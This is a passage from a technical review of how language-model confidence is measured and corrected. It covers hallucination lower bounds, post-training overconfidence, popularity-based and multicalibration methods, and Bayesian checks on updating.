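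Confidence becomes too high when it reflects how well an answer fits the question's type instead of how likely it is to be right. A common way of correcting token probabilities for length can have this effect. It takes the geometric mean over the T tokens of an answer:

confidence = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_T)^(1/T)

Suppose a model gives 40% probability to the first token of a surname and is almost certain of the next three, which only complete the spelling. The probability of the whole name is about 40%, but the geometric mean of the four token probabilities is 0.4^(1/4), or about 80%. This gap may be larger for rare names, because tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, tend to split them into more pieces.

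The training objective also favours general patterns over rare facts. Badhe and colleagues explain that a fact's expected effect on the model's parameters is proportional to how often it appears in training, and that later training on more common material can overwrite it. A model can often predict text better with a generic continuation than with a rare name it has barely learned. In their example, a model may learn that a person born in 18th-century France was probably a peasant, and wrongly apply this to someone who was not.

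### A lower bound on false statements

Some facts are arbitrary, in the sense that no rule allows anyone to work them out. What a particular person ate last Tuesday is one example. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower bound on how often certain models generate plausible but false statements about such facts. The simplest version makes these assumptions:

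- The training documents are independent samples from an unchanging source. Each contains at most one arbitrary fact, and all the facts are true.
- Possible false statements of the same kind far outnumber the true ones.
- The training data give no clue about which unseen statements are true. All are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in the source.

The proof uses the Good–Turing estimate of how much of the source's probability lies on facts missing from the training data:

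probability of unseen facts ≈ (number of facts seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

If 10,000 observations include 2,000 facts that appear once each, the next observation from the source should be a new fact about 20% of the time. This estimate comes from treating the next observation like one removed at random from the 10,000. The removed observation's fact is missing from the remaining 9,999 only if it appeared once, which happens 2,000 times in 10,000.

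This theorem uses a special meaning of calibration, which compares how often the model generates a statement with how often the statement occurs in the source. A model is calibrated if all the statements to which it gives the same probability z have an average probability of z in the source. In the example, a model that only repeated facts from its training data would generate them 100% of the time, although they make up only 80% of the source. A calibrated model would generally have to put about 20% of its probability on unseen statements. It can't tell which of these are true, and nearly all of them are false, so about 20% of its statements would be false.

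With n observations, the following holds for at least 99% of training sets:

false-statement rate ≥ (facts seen once) / n − miscalibration − 300 · (true facts / possible false statements) − 7/√n

With a perfectly calibrated model, 10,000 observations and a million false statements per true one, the guaranteed rate is 0.20 − 0.0003 − 0.07, or about 13%. The last term shrinks as the training set grows, but the middle term, which is 300 divided by the number of false statements per true one, can be large. A birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so that term is 300/364, or 0.82. The result is then negative, so it guarantees nothing.

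The later proof by Kalai and colleagues avoids the factor of 300. It uses the model to classify statements as valid or invalid, by accepting any statement whose probability exceeds 1 divided by the number of possible errors. On an even mix of valid statements and random errors, they show that

error rate ≥ 2 · (misclassification rate) − (valid statements / possible errors) − miscalibration

For birthdays, the middle term is only about 1/364, so a model that can't distinguish correct birthdays from incorrect ones must generate many incorrect ones unless it is badly miscalibrated. The same paper extends the analysis to models that receive questions and can reply "I don't know".

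Both proofs depend on idealized conditions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without the assumption of equal expected frequencies, the original bound's error term grows with the training set, so the bound guarantees nothing once the training set is large enough.

The theorem doesn't limit how well calibrated a model's stated confidence can be. A model could guess a birthday, state 0.3% confidence and be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense. It could also avoid the error by abstaining. Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable. They expect later stages of training to reduce false statements but make models somewhat less calibrated in their sense.

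The bound also doesn't explain most failures on rare facts. It gives no reason for errors on arbitrary facts that appear several times, yet the largest BLOOM model answered only 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten relevant training documents. Judging by Kandpal and colleagues' sample, perhaps three of those ten contained the answer. Limited capacity or too little training on each fact must account for many of these errors.

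### What post-training changes

Huang and colleagues studied post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. They gave 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA to five base models and their post-trained versions. Confidence was the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and a confident error was a wrong answer with at least 95% confidence. Two people checked 500 of these errors and agreed that 98.6% were real mistakes. The shares in the last two columns follow from the paper's counts:

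| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Answers at 95%+ that were right, base | Answers at 95%+ that were right, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 96% | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 97% | 74% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 97% | 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 97% | 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 96% | 77% |

Confident errors rose at least tenfold for every model, and ECE rose from 0.017–0.097 to 0.262–0.400. Confident right answers also increased, but much less. The counts differ between the paper's tables (Qwen3-8B has 1,768 confident errors in one and 924 in another), but both show at least a tenfold rise. On PopQA, the confident errors were concentrated among subjects with 10 to 10,000 page views a month.

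The 95% threshold is less strict than it sounds, because a four-token answer can pass it with a first-token probability of only 81% if the model is certain of the other tokens. Huang and colleagues' prompt instructed the post-trained models to reply with only the name of the answer, which discouraged them from abstaining. Badhe and colleagues describe studies in which post-training made models hedge or refuse more on obscure questions, and this prompt would have hidden much of that effect.

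When allowed to say "I do not know", Qwen3-8B avoided 74.8% of its confident errors but also lost 34.8% of its confident right answers. In the main results, it gave almost three confident right answers for every confident error. At those rates, the instruction would remove more confident right answers than confident errors.

To test whether the chat format caused the overconfidence, Huang and colleagues also gave three post-trained models only the question. Confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral-7B, from 924 to 378 for Qwen3-8B and from 637 to 108 for LLaMA-3-8B. The base models had made 63, 92 and 18 such errors. They conclude that changes to the models' weights account for most of the increase. But on these figures, the share of the increase that remained without the chat format was 51% for Mistral, 34% for Qwen and 15% for LLaMA. The comparison with the base models is also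 inexact, because their prompt included two worked examples.

The public versions of Tülu 3 made more confident errors after each stage of training. The base model made 63. The count rose to 258 after training on example responses, 621 after training on comparisons between better and worse responses, and 852 after reinforcement learning with answers that a program could check. Kirichenko and colleagues found that this last stage also made Tülu 3 abstain less.

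Huang and colleagues trace part of the problem to direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way of training on comparisons. Let Δ be how much training has increased the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. With σ for the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β for a positive constant, the loss and its slope are

loss = −ln σ(βΔ), slope = −β · σ(−βΔ)

The slope of the loss is negative for every finite gap Δ, so widening the gap always lowers the loss, even when the model has no knowledge that would favour one response. The slope flattens as the gap grows.

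The proposed remedy caps the gap, with a lower cap where the starting model was less certain. After one pass through the training data, Mistral-7B made 1,591 confident errors with the cap, only slightly fewer than the 1,630 it made without it. After eight passes, it made 1,559 with the cap and 2,409 without it. The starting model, which had already gone through post-training, made 1,615, so the cap mainly prevented further training from adding confident errors.

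### Where the right answer ranks

If the right answer were the model's close second choice, a system might recover it from the token probabilities. Huang and colleagues tested this on 500 confident errors from each of two post-trained models by finding the rank of the true answer's first token:

| Model and questions | In the top 2 | In the top 5 | In the top 100 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
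| Mistral-7B, PopQA | 10.0% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 42 |
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 24.4% | 46.1% | 91.7% | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 12.6% | 28.1% | 81.0% | 16 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 31.6% | 55.8% | 93.7% | 5 |

The correct token ranked second in only 17% to 20% of errors on TriviaQA, even though its facts are better known, and in 8% to 11% of errors on PopQA. Replacing the first choice with the second would fix few errors, and it would make correct answers wrong unless the system could already identify the wrong ones. Many of the tokens ranked second to fifth were punctuation or word fragments.

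The test can overstate what the model knows, because many names share a first token. It also compares two datasets that differ in more than rarity. Still, a median rank of 42 is near the top of Mistral-7B's 32,768 tokens. This fits the idea that the model has learned what kind of name to expect but not which one.

Huang and colleagues describe the true answers as suppressed, but their results don't show that post-training caused this. In the base version of Mistral-7B, the true token came first in 4.1% of confident errors, about the same as the 3.8% after post-training. The simpler explanation is that neither version had learned the facts.

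Drawing more samples doesn't help much. At a commonly used level of randomness, 68% of Mistral-7B's confident errors and 72% of Qwen3-8B's persisted, and the right answer appeared in only about 7% of Mistral's samples and 6% of Qwen's. Among answers with at least 95% confidence, agreement between samples was little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral and 0.516 for Qwen. Agreement separated them much better in Bani-Harouni and colleagues' trivia test, but that test included answers at every level of confidence.

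Detecting these errors is easier than correcting them. Among confident answers, the remaining uncertainty in the models' next-token probabilities separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.686 for Mistral and 0.732 for Qwen. A probe trained on Mistral-7B's internal activations reached 0.81. Such signals could justify lowering confidence in an answer about a rare subject, but getting a better answer would usually require retrieval.

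## Popular wrong answers and popularity-based correction

Huang and colleagues found signals inside a model that partly separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones. Information from outside the model can also help tell them apart. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked whether models are overconfident in answers that name well-known people and places, and whether measures of popularity can correct their confidence.

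### Three measures of popularity

Suppose someone asks a model who directed a little-known film. The film has articles in 4 language editions of Wikipedia, and its director has articles in 6. The model names a more famous director, who has articles in 60, and is 90% confident.

Ni and colleagues would record three signals for this answer. The popularity of the question's entity is 4, the number of language editions that cover the film. The popularity of the answer is 60, the same count for the director the model named. The third is co-occurrence, the number of Wikipedia documents that mention both the film and that director, which might be zero here.

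They used three sets of questions built from Wikidata:

| Dataset | Answer required | Questions | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Director | 10,964 | 21.0% | 94.2% |
| Songs | Performer | 2,157 | 11.7% | 71.9% |
| Basketball | Player's city of birth | 13,309 | 4.2% | 35.0% |

The six models were Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qwen2.5-7B had the lowest accuracy on every dataset and GPT-3.5 Turbo the highest.

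Confidence was the arithmetic mean of the answer's token probabilities, which inflates confidence in long names. For the surname in the earlier example, this mean is about 85%, higher than the geometric mean. This may explain part of the overconfidence, which was sometimes extreme. On the basketball questions, Qwen2.5-32B averaged 80% confidence and 8% accuracy.

### Which wrong answers the models gave

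Depending on the dataset, about 40% to 70% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's wrong answers named an entity more popular than the right one. For the other five models, the range was 44% to 79%. Ni and colleagues conclude that when models lack a fact, they tend to give a more familiar name instead.

That conclusion has to be checked against chance. If wrong answers as a group were no more popular than right ones, the wrong answer would still be the more popular of the two about half the time. For the five open models, the wrong answer was more popular 44% to 64% of the time on films and songs, which is close to half, and 69% to 79% of the time on basketball. Only the basketball result clearly shows a preference for popular answers.

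The median popularity of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers shows the same contrast. When it got a film's director wrong, the person it named had articles in a median of 5 language editions, compared with 21 for the real director, so it probably didn't usually substitute a famous name. When it got a birthplace wrong, the city it named had articles in a median of 186 editions, compared with 75 for the right city. It also repeated wrong birthplaces more than wrong directors, naming only about 13 different cities per 100 wrong answers, compared with 79 different directors.

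A big city is a sensible guess for a birthplace, but it doesn't justify high confidence.

Models could also err by naming someone closely linked to the question's subject, such as a film's producer instead of its director. Among GPT-3.5 Turbo's wrong answers, 20% to 40% appeared with the question's entity in more Wikipedia documents than the right answer did. For the open models, the share was 5% to 10% for films and 9% to 16% for songs, but 33% to 47% for basketball.

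### When confidence rises with popularity

Ni and colleagues then tested whether popularity predicts confidence among the wrong answers alone. They used partial rank correlations, which measure how well one signal orders the answers by confidence after removing what the other two signals explain. The table gives the range across models:

| Dataset | Co-occurrence | Popularity of answer | Popularity of question's entity |
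|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.179 to 0.499 | −0.112 to 0.310 | 0.045 to 0.060 |
| Songs | 0.140 to 0.656 | −0.014 to 0.205 | −0.008 to 0.105 |
| Basketball | −0.102 to 0.040 | −0.100 to 0.099 | 0.158 to 0.168 |

On questions about films and songs, every model was more confident in wrong answers that often appear alongside the question's entity. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the most accurate model, had the highest correlation between confidence in a wrong answer and how often it appears with the entity, on both topics.

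Basketball was the exception, because confidence in wrong answers had almost no relation to co-occurrence and rose slightly with the player's popularity. Players and cities rarely appear in the same document (the median for wrong answers is one or two shared documents), so the co-occurrence counts vary too little to explain much. These correlations cover only three models because Ni and colleagues left out the Qwen2.5 series, which got very few birthplaces right.

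The correlation between co-occurrence and confidence in wrong answers was no weaker in the larger Qwen2.5 models than in the smallest. On films, it was 0.195 at 7 billion parameters, 0.219 at 14 billion and 0.229 at 32 billion. On songs, it was 0.221, 0.253 and 0.237. The comparison is weak evidence about much larger models. The 32-billion-parameter model was also less accurate than the 14-billion one on both datasets, so the extra size had not improved its knowledge of these facts.

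### Correcting confidence with a small network

Co-occurrence with the question's entity raises confidence in some wrong answers, but it can still help identify errors because right answers usually co-occur with the entity more often. Among film answers that the open models gave with similar confidence, the right ones appeared with that entity in an average of 10 to 16 more documents than the wrong ones.

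Ni and colleagues used this difference to train a small neural network with three hidden layers. It takes the model's confidence and one or more popularity signals, and returns the probability that the answer is right. Its training loss is the logarithmic score. Suppose that, among training answers with 90% confidence, 15% are right when the film and director appear together in no documents and 95% are right when they appear together in ten. The network can learn to return about 15% in the first case and 95% in the second. Isotonic scaling uses only the model's confidence, so it returns the same probability in both cases.

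They fitted a separate network for each model and dataset on half of the questions, and tested it on the other half. If a model's accuracy was below 25% or above 75%, they first discarded answers at random until half were right. These are the average results:

| Method | Confidence on wrong answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 0.765 | 0.356 | 0.322 | 0.839 |
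| Isotonic scaling | 0.305 | 0.038 | 0.156 | 0.837 |
| Network, confidence alone | – | 0.052 | 0.158 | 0.840 |
| Network, confidence and co-occurrence | 0.265 | 0.050 | 0.123 | 0.877 |
| Network, confidence and all three signals | 0.254 | 0.050 | – | – |

Average confidence on wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254, and ECE fell from 0.356 to 0.050. Almost none of the fall in ECE came from popularity. The same network reached an ECE of 0.052 when it received only the model's confidence, and isotonic scaling reached 0.038. Isotonic scaling also achieved 90% of the fall in confidence on wrong answers.

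Popularity itself contributes better discrimination between right and wrong answers. Adding co-occurrence raised AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877, so the share of right–wrong answer pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from about 16% to 12%. The Brier score fell from 0.158 to 0.123.

A network trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers can be overconfident in ordinary use, where right answers may be much rarer. Qwen2.5-32B got only 8% of birthplaces right, so an answer that such a network scored at 50% would be right only about 8% of the time. Ni and colleagues repeated the test with the original mix of answers. Co-occurrence again improved AUROC, from 0.835 to 0.876, but ECE rose slightly, from 0.031 to 0.041. Isotonic scaling had a lower ECE, 0.017.

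### Why co-occurrence works

Co-occurrence produced most of the improvement. Ni and colleagues also report how often a simple cut-off correctly sorts answers into right and wrong. Using the model's confidence alone, it sorted 77.1% correctly. Separately adding the popularity of the question's entity raised this to 77.9%, the popularity of the answer to 78.7%, and co-occurrence to 82.6%. Adding all three raised it to 83.7%.

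Part of the reason may be that counting shared documents is partly a way of looking up the answer, which has little to do with popularity. A film's Wikipedia article usually names its director, so a right answer will nearly always share at least one document with the film. For the open models, the median wrong director shared none or one. On films, co-occurrence alone sorted 87.6% of answers correctly, compared with 81.9% for the model's confidence. A system that can search Wikipedia for the count could also retrieve the article and correct the answer.

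With all three signals, the share of answers sorted correctly rose by 9.5 points on films and 7.3 on songs, but only 3.1 on basketball, where this check helps least. The gains were also smaller for the most accurate model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. On films, its share rose from 78.6% to 82.5%, compared with a rise from 82.0% to 94.7% for Qwen2.5-7B.

To avoid the need for an outside source, Ni and colleagues asked the models to estimate the popularity signals themselves. Using all three estimates raised the average share sorted correctly to 79.0%, a gain less than a third as large as the one from the real counts. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on films, the estimates lowered the share to 75.2%.

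A network fitted to one model or dataset lost much of its calibration when applied to another. It had an average ECE of 0.106 on a different model with the same dataset. Its ECE on a different dataset was 0.147, slightly worse than the 0.137 of a network that used confidence alone. Co-occurrence still improved AUROC, from 0.830 to 0.861 across models and from 0.828 to 0.845 across datasets.

All these results are correlations, so they don't show that an answer's popularity causes the excess confidence. The questions have short factual answers, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. Ni and colleagues had no access to the models' training data, so they used Wikipedia as a stand-in.

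### Counts from the training data itself

Two studies used models with public training data, so they didn't need a stand-in for that data. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched the 4 trillion tokens used to train the OLMo-2 models. Its system retrieves documents before answering if the names in the question appear there fewer than 1,000 times on average. It also checks each sentence the model writes and retrieves documents if two names the sentence connects never appear within 1,000 tokens of each other in the training data.

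In another of their film examples, the model wrongly named Mario Camerini as the director. A method that monitors token probabilities found little uncertainty about the name and instead flagged a word copied from the question. The co-occurrence check caught the error because the names never appeared together in the training data.

On two sets of multi-step questions, the system raised the share of exactly correct answers by 5 to 12 points over the best competing method for each OLMo-2 model. Counts from OLMo-2's training data also helped models whose own data are secret, such as GPT-5-chat, which improved by 8.7 points on one set and 5.5 on the other. This suggests that different developers' training data overlap a great deal.

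These gains reflect better decisions about when to search, and probably better search queries too. They don't measure calibration, since the system never produces a probability. Min and colleagues also stress that the check can signal a possible error when two names never appear together, but can't rule one out when they do, because they may appear together for an unrelated reason.

Word counts work much less well when they don't pair the question with the answer. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) counted how often short phrases from questions and answers occurred in the 1.3 trillion tokens used to train the RedPajama models. For the 7-billion-parameter model, phrase counts from open-ended questions separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6, and the model's own token probabilities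 did better. Even very frequent answers were often wrong.

Combining the counts with token probabilities helped a little. On TriviaQA, the best classifier's accuracy rose from 77.6% to 78.1%, but this gain was well within the variation between runs. On a set of Google searches, it rose from 64.2% to 73.3%, but those results varied widely between runs. Having the real training data did not make up for the lack of a direct link between the question and the answer.

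### How much training data lies near a question

Popularity counts need a name to look up. A density estimate can work for any question, because it measures how much of the training text is similar to it. Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, used a second model to turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. For a question q and training texts x₁ to xₙ, the density is

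density(q) = (1/n) · Σᵢ K(xᵢ, q)

The function K is large when a text is close to the question and falls towards zero as the distance grows. A setting called the bandwidth controls how quickly it falls.

Unlike Ni and colleagues, they tested the effect of changing the training data. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on about 100,000 exam questions, plus material based on 1,000 questions from the MMLU test, a large multiple-choice exam. For each of those 1,000 questions, different versions of the training data included up to three paraphrases, an exact copy, or both. Accuracy on those questions rose with the amount of added material, and density, which is calculated without the model's answers, predicted the rise.

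Planting test questions is an extreme case, and results with ordinary training data were weaker. Kirchenbauer and colleagues divided the training text of Pythia 6.9B into 3.5 billion passages of about 50 words. They measured perplexity, which is high when a model gives a text low probability. Training passages had lower perplexity when density was high, meaning they had many close neighbours. For MMLU questions, density had no reliable relation to the perplexity of the question, and the perplexity of the right answer fell only slightly as density rose.

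The result also depended on which passages the density estimate used. Higher density was associated with lower perplexity when measured with a passage's 1,000 nearest neighbours, but weakly associated with higher perplexity when measured with a random sample of the training data. In the full formula, the random sample far outweighs the neighbours, which make up less than one in a million of the passages.

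Another experiment removed one subject at a time from the fine-tuning data. Density fell for test questions on the removed subject, as expected, but the changes in accuracy were small and inconsistent.

*LMD3* uses density to predict accuracy and perplexity, but did not test whether it improves confidence estimates. Density depends only on the question, so it cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. A question about an obscure fact about a famous subject can also lie close to many texts on that subject, none of which contains the answer. Density could at most help set the general level of confidence for a type of question.

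### Calibrating within groups

A general level for each type of question can still be useful. Ni and colleagues report a single ECE for all the questions in a dataset, and this pooling can hide opposite errors on common and rare subjects, as in the earlier example of 200 answers at 80% confidence.

Multicalibration requires confidence to match accuracy within each of many groups, even when a question belongs to more than one, such as "mathematics" and "school level". The basic algorithm finds the combination of group and confidence level with the largest error, giving more weight to combinations that cover more answers. It shifts the confidences in that combination by their average error, then repeats the search.

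In the 200-answer example, the algorithm would raise confidence to 90% for common subjects and lower it to 70% for rare ones, matching each group's accuracy. Shifting a set of equal confidences by their average error Δ lowers their Brier score by Δ². Here Δ is 0.1 in size for both groups, so the overall score falls from 0.16 to 0.15. Discrimination also improves, with AUROC rising from 0.50 to 0.66, because answers about common subjects now rank above answers about rare ones.

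Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, applied the idea to four open models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They formed groups either by clustering questions with similar meanings or by asking the model yes-or-no questions, such as whether a prompt involves mathematics.

The basic algorithm overfitted because some combinations of group and confidence level contained few answers. Detommaso and colleagues therefore changed it to correct larger sets of answers at a time and to stop once the Brier score on held-out answers no longer improved. On MMLU, most of the gain again came from simple scaling that ignores groups, which lowered the average Brier score from 0.305 with the original confidence (the probability of "True") to 0.228. The score was 0.252 with basic multicalibration and 0.225 with the improved version.

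The benefit was clearer within individual topics. Across 16 MMLU topics, using groups based on the model's yes-or-no answers, the squared gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.091 with the original confidence, 0.027 with simple scaling and 0.023 with improved multicalibration. The improved version beat simple scaling on every topic, usually by a small margin. On security questions, the gap was 0.024 with the improved version and 0.038 with simple scaling.

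Multicalibration needs answers marked right or wrong from every group that matters. In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) developed a method that can adjust to a new mix of subjects without marked answers from that mix. They had found that LLaMA-65B's ECE was lower over all of MMLU than on most of the 57 subjects, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

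The recalibrator is a 7-billion-parameter model that takes 20 questions, without answers, and predicts how reliable the larger model will be on similar questions. For each of ten confidence thresholds, it estimates the share of answers above that threshold that will be right. These estimates can be used to calculate the accuracy of answers between two thresholds. Suppose the recalibrator predicts that 80% of the 100 answers above 70% confidence are right, and 90% of the 60 answers above 80% confidence. That makes 80 and 54 right answers, so 26 of the 40 answers between 70% and 80% confidence are predicted to be right, and their confidence should be changed to 65%.

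The training data were 20,000 artificial mixtures of subjects, such as 80% biology and 20% history, with known accuracy. Errors that overstated reliability counted five times as much as errors that understated it. These are the average ECEs on new mixtures of MMLU subjects:

| Method | PaLM2-Large | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 0.063 | 0.109 |
| Temperature scaling, all subjects | 0.063 | 0.099 |
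| Temperature scaling, 20 marked answers | 0.079 | 0.120 |
| Few-shot recalibration | 0.053 | 0.074 |

Temperature scaling with 20 marked answers from the new mixture made calibration worse. The recalibrator did better without any marked answers from that mixture. For PaLM2-Large, however, the original confidence had a lower ECE than the recalibrated confidence on 38% of the mixtures.

The method works only on multiple-choice questions. The MMLU mixtures also combined subjects from the recalibrator's training data. In a separate language-inference test on subject areas absent from that data, its threshold gave the intended 90% accuracy in 74% of cases, compared with 63% for a threshold from a single curve fitted to all the training areas.

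Neither study grouped questions by popularity. Multicalibration could use such groups directly, while few-shot recalibration would have to infer from the questions that their subjects are obscure.

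## How new evidence should change confidence

Information about a question's subject can help set a model's confidence before it sees any evidence. Bayes' rule then gives the change in confidence that each new piece of evidence warrants. The rule is simplest in terms of odds. A claim with probability p has odds of p / (1 − p), so a probability of 40% means odds of 0.4 / 0.6, or 2/3. For a claim H and evidence E,

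P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] · [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The posterior odds, on the left, equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a model gives a claim a 40% chance of being true, and a test is positive for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. A positive result is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so the odds rise from 2/3 to 8/3 and the probability to 72.7%. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.8, or 1/4, so the odds fall from 2/3 to 1/6 and the probability to 14.3%.

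### Weight of evidence

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, calls the last term the weight of evidence. He had been the main statistical assistant to Alan Turing, who used such weights in wartime codebreaking and measured them in decibans (Good, 1979, *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*). A weight in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In the example, the log odds start at −1.76 decibans, and a positive result adds 6.02, raising them to 4.26.

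I. J. Good objects to measuring the strength of evidence by how much it changes a probability. A rise from 50% to 75% and a rise from 75% to 100% are both 25 percentage points, but the first needs a likelihood ratio of 3, while no finite ratio can produce the second.

For two pieces of evidence E and F, the total weight is

W(E and F) = W(E) + W(F | E)

where W(F | E) is the weight of F for someone who already knows E. If the two are conditionally independent, meaning that once the truth of the claim is fixed, neither affects the probability of the other, then W(F | E) equals W(F) and the separate weights add. Two independent positive tests multiply the odds by 16 and raise confidence from 40% to 91.4%.

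If a second source only repeats the first, its agreement is certain whether the claim is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and confidence should stay at 72.7%. Suppose instead that the second source copies the first report half of the time and otherwise runs its own independent test. After a positive first report, it will agree with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. Agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises confidence only to 80%. Disagreement still counts as much as it would from a fully independent source, because it shows that the second source did not copy.

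### Checks that need no right answer

Researchers can check whether a model's changes in confidence about a claim are coherent, meaning consistent with Bayes' rule, without knowing whether the claim is true. But they usually can't calculate what the model's new confidence should be, because nobody knows the exact likelihoods for most real documents.

Irrelevant evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave confidence in a claim unchanged, but it can be hard to tell which evidence is irrelevant. If a search finds support for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, a page of unrelated results means the search failed to find support, and confidence should fall from 40% to 14.3%. Some of the fall in confidence that Kim and colleagues measured after irrelevant text could therefore be reasonable, if the models treated the text as the best evidence anyone had found.

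The order of the evidence should not matter either, because multiplying the likelihood ratios in a different order gives the same product. A positive result and an independent negative one return confidence to 40% in either order. In the experiment on people in *Fooling Yourself* (2026), each informative draw should move a Bayesian's log odds up or down by 0.4055, the natural logarithm of 1.5, so only the difference between the numbers of draws on each side affects the result. Order does matter when it is itself informative, for example because someone chose to present the strongest evidence first.

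Expected future confidence should also equal present confidence. Averaging over every possible piece of evidence e gives

Σₑ P(e) · P(H | e) = Σₑ P(H and e) = P(H)

In the example, the chance of a positive result is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, and the average posterior is 0.44 × 0.727 + 0.56 × 0.143 = 0.40, the same as the prior. If a model's average posterior would be higher than its current confidence, its current confidence is too low.

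Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned it into a check for language models by fitting a straight line across many questions:

change in confidence = β₀ + β₁ · (earlier confidence)

For a Bayesian, the slope β₁ should be zero. A positive slope means that confidence tends to move further in the direction it already leaned, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. The slope alone does not reveal a uniform drift. If confidence always rose by five points, β₁ would be zero even though every change was predictable.

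### How far confidence should move

The size of the changes provides another check. Write p for present confidence and p′ for future confidence. Since p′ averages p, the expected squared movement is

E[(p′ − p)²] = E[p′²] − p² = p(1 − p) − E[p′(1 − p′)]

The quantity p(1 − p) measures uncertainty. It is largest at 50% confidence and zero at 0% or 100%. Expected squared movement should therefore equal the expected fall in uncertainty. In the example, uncertainty starts at 0.240:

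| Result | Probability | New confidence | Squared movement | New uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.44 | 0.727 | 0.107 | 0.198 |
| Negative | 0.56 | 0.143 | 0.066 | 0.122 |
| Average | – | 0.400 | 0.084 | 0.156 |

The average fall is 0.240 − 0.156 = 0.084, the same as the average squared movement.

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, built statistical tests on the equality between how much a rational person's beliefs should move on average and how much their uncertainty should fall. The equality holds for any kind of evidence and over any number of steps. Movement greater than the fall in uncertainty suggests overreaction to evidence or neglect of the prior, while smaller movement suggests underreaction or confirmation bias. In forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people, average movement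 was 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty.

Even a single sequence of confidences can suggest that a model isn't updating as a Bayesian would. To measure the total movement, square each change in confidence and add the squares. If a Bayesian starts at 50% and eventually learns the truth, the total is 0.25 on average. Augenblick and Rabin show that it can exceed 2.69 at most 5% of the time. Five swings between 10% and 90% are enough to pass that limit, because they add up to 3.2.

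A rational model can fail these checks if researchers can't measure its confidence exactly. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) calculates that independent random errors with variance σ² add 2σ² to the average squared movement at each step, so a perfect Bayesian appears to overreact. With a typical error of 10 percentage points, that adds 0.02 per step, about a quarter of the true movement in the example. The errors also push He and colleagues' slope below zero, because a reading that is too high makes the next change look too low. To correct for these effects, the paper estimates the noise from how often successive movements reverse and, in the slope calculation, replaces the earlier confidence with the reading before it. On a simulated Bayesian, the corrections reduced the apparent excess movement from 0.024 per step to about zero.

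Passing the movement check is weak evidence of good updating. The gap between expected movement and the expected fall in uncertainty equals

(2p − 1) · (p − E[p′])

which is zero whenever p is 50%. A model that always moved from 50% to 75% would pass, although the martingale check would catch it. A model that ignored all evidence would pass both. Opposite errors can also cancel. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, so a pooled average could look rational.

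### Allowing for an unreliable source

A model often reads about a test result instead of seeing it. The way to allow for mistakes in the report is to include them in the likelihoods. Suppose the source reports the opposite of the actual result 10% of the time. The probability of a positive report is then

if the claim is true: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

if the claim is false: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26

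The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 2.85, so a positive report should raise confidence from 40% to 65.5% instead of 72.7%.

The source's error rate also limits how convincing any report can be. Even if the underlying test were perfect, a positive report from this source would have a likelihood ratio of only 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Confidence could rise from 40% to at most 85.7%, however conclusive the reported result sounded.

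Several reports from the same source are not independent when its error rate is unknown. Suppose a source is equally likely to be 90% accurate or to guess at random. Its average accuracy is 70%, so one report in favour of the claim has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33. Two such reports, based on separate observations, should raise confidence from 40% to 73.1%. Squaring 2.33 would give 78.4%, which is too high because if one report is a guess, so is the other.

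### A fixed claim and the current best answer

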